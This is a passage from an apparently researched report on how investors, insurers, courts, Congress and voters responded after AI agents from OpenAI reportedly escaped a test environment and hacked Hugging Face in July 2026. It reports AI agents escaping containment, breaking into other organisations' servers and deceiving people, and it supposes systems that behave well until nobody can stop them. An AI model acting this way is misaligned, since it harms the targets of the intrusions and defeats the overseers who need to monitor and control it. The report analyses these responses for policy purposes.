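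Chip shares recovered within days, although none of the executives had changed his mind. On Thursday 17 September, Intel rose by as much as 10% to its highest price in more than two months, and Nvidia gained for the third day in a row, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates on Wednesday, as investors expected, and they now expected fewer rises to follow. Kurschat (2026), in *Chip-Rally nimmt Fahrt auf*, thought the recovery was mainly a reaction to interest rates and that new warnings could interrupt it.

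Chip shares fell on 28 September, the first Monday after OpenAI announced its second pause. In Seoul, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell by more than 4%, and several European chip shares fell by 1% to 2%. finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026) lists the pause as one of several reasons. In New York, Intel fell by 5.5% and AMD by 3.7%, but NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?* attributes this to investors selling after a strong week. Intel's shares still cost $116.30 after the fall, more than their high of $111 on 17 September.

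Investors had shown no such concern about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July (Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped from a secure test environment*, 2026). The Philadelphia index rose by more than 5% that day, its best day in a month, because investors thought chip shares had become cheap (Asianet Newsable, *S&P 500, Dow Snap Three-Day Losses*, 2026). It rose again on the first full day of trading after the disclosure, and The Standard's *Wall Street indexes dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus* attributes that day's trading to company results and oil.

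In October, chip shares fell much further for reasons unrelated to safety. According to NDTV Profit's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Falls As Reports On OpenAI Sink Chipmakers*, they lost 3.4% on 8 October after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion some outlets had reported. The following week was the chip index's worst since March 2025. CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* attributes that fall to inflation and doubts that AI spending would pay off.

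| Date in 2026 | News | Change in chip shares |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role in the attack | More than +5% |
| 22 July | First full day of trading after the disclosure | +0.4% |
| 14 September | AI executives call for slower development | −5.9% |
| 8 October | OpenAI's revenue is lower than some had reported | −3.4% |
| 12–16 October | Inflation, doubts about AI spending | −11.4% |

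One day's trading can't isolate the effect of one piece of news, and a strong rally could have hidden a small reaction in July. But the pattern is what one would expect if investors were estimating chip sales. An AI system that breaks into another company's servers doesn't reduce demand for chips, and may increase it if companies buy AI to defend themselves. A promise to develop AI more slowly could reduce that demand, even if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

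### Who would pay for restraint

If investors came to believe in a slowdown, it would be costly for chip makers and the companies that rent out computing power. These companies and their lenders would have good reason to lobby against one. The large buyers of chips and computing power would have less reason to resist. HSBC's Max Kettner thought a slower build-out could eventually make AI companies more profitable, according to Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026).

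The buyers gain only if their rivals slow down too. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and Luria expected that either everyone would slow down or nobody would. So the rise in Meta's shares on 14 September suggests that shareholders would give some support to an agreement among developers, but it isn't evidence that they would reward Meta for stopping alone. That support would help if each company is willing to hold back as long as the others do.

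The sell-off barely changed the cost of restraint. A fall in a company's share price makes it more expensive to raise money only if the fall lasts, and shares had regained most of their losses by the end of the week.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to go public. In the interview that Fortune published on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. His stated reason was that OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments and the rest of the industry (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

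OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In late June, the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027 because technology shares, including those of the newly listed SpaceX, had become volatile (The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026)). According to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026), bankers said that OpenAI could list in 2026 if it accepted a valuation below $1 trillion, which Altman called a "nonstarter". In August, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. She added that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility (Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026)).

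Altman may well have been sincere about safety, but he gave up little that OpenAI hadn't already planned to give up. Postponing a listing also doesn't slow AI development. It spares a company from pressure by public shareholders and from having to publish its accounts and describe its risks to them. Anthropic kept preparing to list at a value of about $2 trillion, although its chief executive had started the debate (The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026)).

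The postponement also makes SoftBank's 13% fall harder to interpret. Its shares had dropped by up to 12% in June on the first report of a delay, so investors in September may have been reacting to Altman's remark about the listing as much as to the call for a slowdown.

### Why a share price can leave out a catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, nearly all of it to people who own none of its shares. The expected harm is $1 trillion, as much as the company is worth. But shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so even if the victims took everything the company had, the shareholders' expected loss would be only $10 billion, and the shares would fall by about 1%.

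A danger that could kill everyone might not lower share prices relative to other investments. Suppose an investor expects her shares to be worth $110 next year and a bank deposit to be worth $105, provided that people survive. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, the expected values fall to $99 and $94.50. Shares are still better by the same proportion, so the danger gives her no reason to move her money to the bank. She could bet that share prices will crash, but she couldn't spend her winnings if everyone died.

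Investors have also been slow to recognise catastrophes that they could survive and profit from predicting. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices in London hardly reflected the risk of the First World War until the last week of July 1914, days before Britain entered it. In 2020, the S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost a third of its value in less than five weeks. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence that a danger is small.

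### What interest rates might reveal

The investor in the example could also spend her money now. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this option to argue in *AGI and the EMH* that interest rates are a better measure of expectations about AI than share prices. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all available information.) People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them very rich, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so interest rates rise.

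A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg* + *p*,

where *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the yearly growth of their consumption, *θ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer, and *p* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, *g* is 2% and *p* is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30% a year, it is about 31%. If they instead expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, it is about 8%.

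Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found that long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. They also cited research in which people who expected to die early, or who feared a nuclear war, saved less. In early 2023, the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation. This low rate led Chow and his co-authors to conclude that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or end the world within those 30 years.

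Critics doubt that people who expect a catastrophe can influence interest rates, because they would have to borrow heavily and spend, and banks don't lend large sums to people who have no plan to repay them. Chow and his co-authors answered that an investor can bet on higher rates and profit as soon as others come round to her view, which could be years before any disaster. This works only if others come round in time, and in 1914 investors did so only at the last moment.

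Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may instead save more, which lowers interest rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US bonds around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term interest rates fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

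A moderate fear of extinction would be hard to detect in interest rates. Altman told Fortune that it was unacceptable to take a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. If every investor expected a risk of that size and none afterwards, the ten-year bond rate would rise by only about one percentage point, and the 30-year rate by about a third of a point. American interest rates rose in the autumn of 2026, but The Business Times attributes this to inflation and to heavy borrowing by companies and the government. Since some of that borrowing pays for data centres, AI can raise interest rates without anyone expecting either a catastrophe or extraordinary growth.

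### Insurers

Insurance can give companies a price signal that share prices don't, because an insurer loses money if its customer causes harm. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $500 million loss. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year, and a developer that halved the risk could save $5 million a year. Insurers also inspect their customers, as they have long done with factories and ships.

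Insurers are reluctant to cover AI because a single faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026, optional exclusions for harm from generative AI took effect in the standard general liability wording that many American insurers use.

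Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty chatbots. Another start-up, AIUC, tests AI agents against a safety standard and offers up to $50 million of cover. These policies could pay for an incident as small as the attack on Hugging Face, but they could cover little of the cost of a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

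An insurance exclusion can make a company more careful, since it has to pay for accidents itself. But if a catastrophe costs more than the company owns, the company bears only part of the loss. Governments have dealt with such risks before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plants must carry private insurance, now $500 million per site, and share larger losses up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about losses beyond that. The law made insurance possible by capping what the industry could owe, but the cap also limited the industry's financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

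### Damages for a disaster nobody could sue over

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay in advance for disasters too large for any court to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts hold developers strictly liable for harm from certain dangerous AI systems, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. When such a system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of something much worse, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the risk nobody can insure.

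Suppose that each year a system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer bear the full expected cost, a court would award $1 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.1) after the smaller accident, on top of the $50 million. If the developer halved the risk of catastrophe and the court recognised this, the developer would owe $500 million less after such an accident. That saves an average of $50 million a year, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that much a year on the improvement.

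If investors expected such awards, they would have a reason to value a developer's shares less after an incident that did little damage but revealed a serious fault. The fall in the share price could then put pressure on the developer's managers well before a court decided the case.

The greatest weakness is that the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The developer would owe $10 billion if the court put the chance at one in 10,000, but $100 million if it put the chance at one in a million. Experts' estimates for AI differ by at least that factor of 100, so a careful company could be ruined because a jury believed the wrong expert.

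American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards above nine times the actual damage would be constitutional. The award in the example is 20 times. Weil accepts that his proposal departs from current law, and legislatures could authorise parts of it. Courts are also slow. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and in 2008, 19 years after the accident, the Supreme Court cut this to about $500 million.

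The method also works only if small accidents come before the large one. If AI systems learn to behave well until nobody can stop them, there may be few cases to bring. Weil's formula compensates by making awards larger when accidents are rarer. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance instead of 10%, the punitive damages would be $10 billion. Few companies could pay that, so Weil would also require developers to carry insurance against such awards. But insurers have been excluding AI from their ordinary policies.

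## The US government and voters, July to December 2026

Investors hardly reacted to the attack on Hugging Face, but between July and December 2026 American politicians wrote letters, opened investigations, sued OpenAI and introduced bills. By early December, Congress had passed none of the safety bills, and most of the legal duties on frontier developers came from laws older than the attack. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, which made new laws more likely, though few voters seem to have been thinking about an AI catastrophe.

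The table sorts the main responses by their legal force, starting with the weakest:

| Response | Legal force | Did the July attack cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's rejection of new rules, 14 September | Statement | Indirectly, since he was answering warnings that followed it |
| House AI safety caucus, 19 November | Statement of intent | Largely, according to its founders |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Investigation | No, it reportedly began earlier |
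| California's case against OpenAI, 16 November | Investigation, then a lawsuit | Yes |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary agreement | Probably in part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Bill | No, its sponsors published the draft in June |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, 23 September | Bill | In part |
| Illinois audit law, 6 July | Signed law | No |
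| New York's frontier AI law, December 2025 | Signed law, in effect from January 2027 | No |
| California's frontier AI law, September 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | No |
| EU powers over the largest models | In effect since August 2026 | No |

The attack helped cause several of the weaker responses but none of the laws, partly because passing a law takes longer than writing a letter.

### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

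Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, he also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China.

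The next day, ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked House leaders to pass AI safety laws quickly. They called the attack and similar incidents at other companies "warning shots". Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that Congress was less qualified to write such rules than the people building AI. He then cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted until after the election, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports.

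Two weeks after his "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

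The accord shows that a president who denies a danger may still want to be seen doing something about it. It came 11 weeks after the attack but 17 days after Amodei's essay, so the executives' warnings probably influenced it at least as much as the attack did. It doesn't commit anyone to slow down. Trump still described AI as a race, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

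### Investigations and a lawsuit

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation specifically into the attack.

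State officials had moved sooner. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told the company to preserve all its records of the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September and sued on 16 November. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

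Bonta's suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, which partly supports Trump's claim that governments already have powers over AI companies. But California could use these laws only after the attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million, probably less than it spent on computing power to investigate the attack.

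The suit also asks the court to make OpenAI monitor its models, test them securely and give up any profits from its risky practices. Such an order would matter far more than the fines, because it would give somebody outside OpenAI authority over how the company tests its models. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. A court could take years to decide the case, and by then OpenAI will be testing very different models.

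### Kill switches and audits

Soon after the attack, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let federal officials step in if a system was causing harm. The Senate blocked a similar bill by Republican John Kennedy in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Bill Gates thought the idea misguided because AI agents cannot yet seize computers and resist a shutdown, and he preferred mandatory monitoring.

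The July attack mostly supports Gates's view. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they had done, but it took a week to find out, and a kill switch would not have helped during that week. It would be more useful against a system that people had detected but could no longer stop by ordinary means, but only if the system had not copied itself beyond its developer's reach.

The FRONTIER Act is more detailed. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had published most of it on 4 June as part of a 269-page draft. They introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The attack may have made the bill seem more urgent, but the sponsors didn't get the idea from it.

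Under the June draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The July attack did far less harm than the draft's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives as the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

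Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a stronger power in the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", or to stop using it internally. This is close to the legal part of the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare. The power over internal use matters because the July agents and the most dangerous systems in *AI 2027* were still inside the company that made them.

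In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI, a practice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses barely affected. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan might go ahead without him.

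Eleven related bills cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it a "frustratingly slow process".

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop advanced development until the department had staff and safety rules. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above a threshold, which the House bill sets at 10²⁵ computing operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice that many. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard.

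Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let AI companies continue if their own leaders admitted they were losing control. He was responding to the executives' warnings as well as to the attack, and had already called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025. Some allies thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he preferred a more measured approach.

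The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, founded on 19 November, includes both supporters of the ban and people who want lighter rules. Casar and Obernolte are both members. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites the July attack and Anthropic's break-ins as reasons for creating the caucus. The caucus plans to have experts and developers brief Congress after a serious incident. It has no legal powers, but it could shorten the time between an incident and a workable proposal.

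### Laws that were already there

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. As passed, the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody is killed or injured, although some kinds of deception by a model also count. The July attack hurt nobody, so it is doubtful that the law required anyone to report it.

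New York's law requires developers to register from November 2026 and, from January 2027, to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois added outside audits with a law signed on 6 July, days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These states had studied the danger and acted before any well-known AI attack. That is better evidence of foresight than most people worried about AI would have expected.

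Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to weaken such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. On 1 July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can override some of these laws. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

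### Europe and China

The European Union had also written its rules before the attack. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, but legislators had fixed that date in 2024. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, compared with California's $2,500 per violation. But the duties mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so they may not cover experimental models like the one in the July attack, which OpenAI never planned to release.

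The EU postponed other parts of the Act just as the Commission was gaining these powers. An amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices will now start in August 2028. The delay is a sign of the pressure to loosen AI rules, but it matters less for a catastrophe than the Commission's new powers do, because these duties are mostly about discrimination and faulty products. In the same amendment, legislators quickly agreed to act on a harm that everyone could see, banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

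In late September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump's government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries agreed to hold another exchange by November. The channel could help in an emergency like the one in July, if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and the government there suspected it was deliberate, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

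### The midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and now hold 30 of the 50 governorships. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress.

That figure is surprisingly high for a subject that hardly anyone names as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls, mostly because the questions differ. Voters could call several things a major factor, and Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked above data centres. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing against Republicans.

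Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states that day, and chose new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. These figures come from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, published after officials had counted all 41. News reports disagreed about the results because some appeared before the count had finished. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, for example, listed 45 measures, of which 33 had passed by the next morning.

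Sophia Chen, in *Election results 2026*, cites a higher Ballotpedia count for the whole year, with 47 measures decided by 4 November and 46 of them in favour of limits. Many of these votes capped data centres' power demand, often at 25 megawatts, and others paused construction for a few months or gave residents a say. Few banned data centres altogether.

### Water, electricity and the end of the world

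In August, three survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and 65% opposed having one built nearby. When the researchers asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its makers, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Even that group includes people who worry about jobs or privacy rather than catastrophe.

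Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after controlling for party loyalty. This doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote, since people may dislike data centres because Trump supports them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists lost jobs, rising utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues on which candidates campaigned.

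CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports, however, that most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and that these were the voters who opposed data centres. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year, before the attack, in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Voters may therefore support safety rules without thinking much about extinction, but politicians will probably begin with what made people angry.

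On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The bill needed 60 votes to advance, and the Senate has not found that many for a kill switch.

Anger about electricity could still slow AI development by accident, since companies need data centres to train and run their models. About a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 is in Texas, whose new governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. But analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect companies to build in other states. Limits on new data centres also leave the existing ones running and make them more valuable to their owners. None of the 41 measures would have made OpenAI watch its agents more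 closely in July.

### How many Republicans a law would need

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a bill backed by all 56 Democrats still needs four Republicans. The Democrats can probably find four, since Hawley and Kennedy have already pushed for AI rules.

A veto is much harder to overcome. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. Overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers:

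| | Votes needed to override | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto would require about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators to vote against a president of their own party. The new House caucus began with eight Republicans, including Moran, a co-chair. Even if all eight voted to override, Democrats could need another 23 Republicans.

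Some people welcome the threat of a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks it could lead Congress to pass light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Such rules would suit people who think existing laws are nearly enough, but not anyone who thinks companies need to slow down.

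Congress also has ways around a veto. Wiblin lists four: popular measures that could win two thirds of both chambers, additions to bills a president can hardly refuse (such as the annual defence bill), Senate votes on Trump's nominees, and hearings at which company staff must answer under oath. In November, leaders of both parties supported using the defence bill to restrict chip sales to China, after a scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage. Wiblin would also like to use bills like this to fund the federal office that tests AI models, for which the June draft proposed $100 million a year.

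Hearings may be the most useful of the four in the short run, because Democrats can hold them without Republican votes. The hearings could force OpenAI and Anthropic to reveal what models they are training and which safety tests produced embarrassing results. Outsiders need this information to judge the companies' pauses.

Even if Congress acts on its first day, 166 days will have passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 2.6-fold in that time. If a law takes as long as the one after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it will be enacted in December 2027.

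### Preparing for another shock

Wiblin doesn't think the workarounds will be enough. He wants companies to slow down while their models are at about the human level, to allow time for testing and better safety methods. He sees no supermajority in Congress for rules that would achieve this. The July attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support for action. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto would take another event at least as shocking.

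It might be an attack like July's that interrupts services people use every day, or one in which the agents are plainly seeking power over the long term. At worst, AI could disable a power grid or cause a pandemic. Wiblin thinks the days and weeks afterward could decide AI policy, and that some people should therefore prepare for them now, above all by drafting good laws.

Wiblin expects politics to be very different by then. Today's proposals are designed to interfere with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference for its own sake. Most of the legislators involved would know little about AI and would need a simple message for voters, which he predicts will be "ban superintelligence".

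The ozone treaty and the test ban support his argument about preparation, because both relied on years of earlier work. His argument that a shock is needed is less convincing. The midterms changed Congress more than the attack did, and Democrats need support from only a modest minority of Republicans, whose voters mostly want AI rules. Trump has also shifted a little already, from calling the fears a hoax to signing an accord about them.

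A shock such as an attack on the power grid could strengthen Trump's main argument, that the United States must beat China, especially if people suspected China of being behind it. In November, failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, and officials had to deny that the failures were part of a coordinated attack by another country. If AI agents cause the next failure and leave poor records, Congress could spend the decisive weeks arguing about who did it.

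The call to ban superintelligence would be hard to turn into law quickly. The Sanders–Casar bill restricts systems that show signs of approaching superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people and, according to Crowell & Moring, the ability to speed up AI research. Systems at OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown these abilities. A broad ban could therefore apply to systems that companies already use, while a narrower one might not apply to anything until it was too late.
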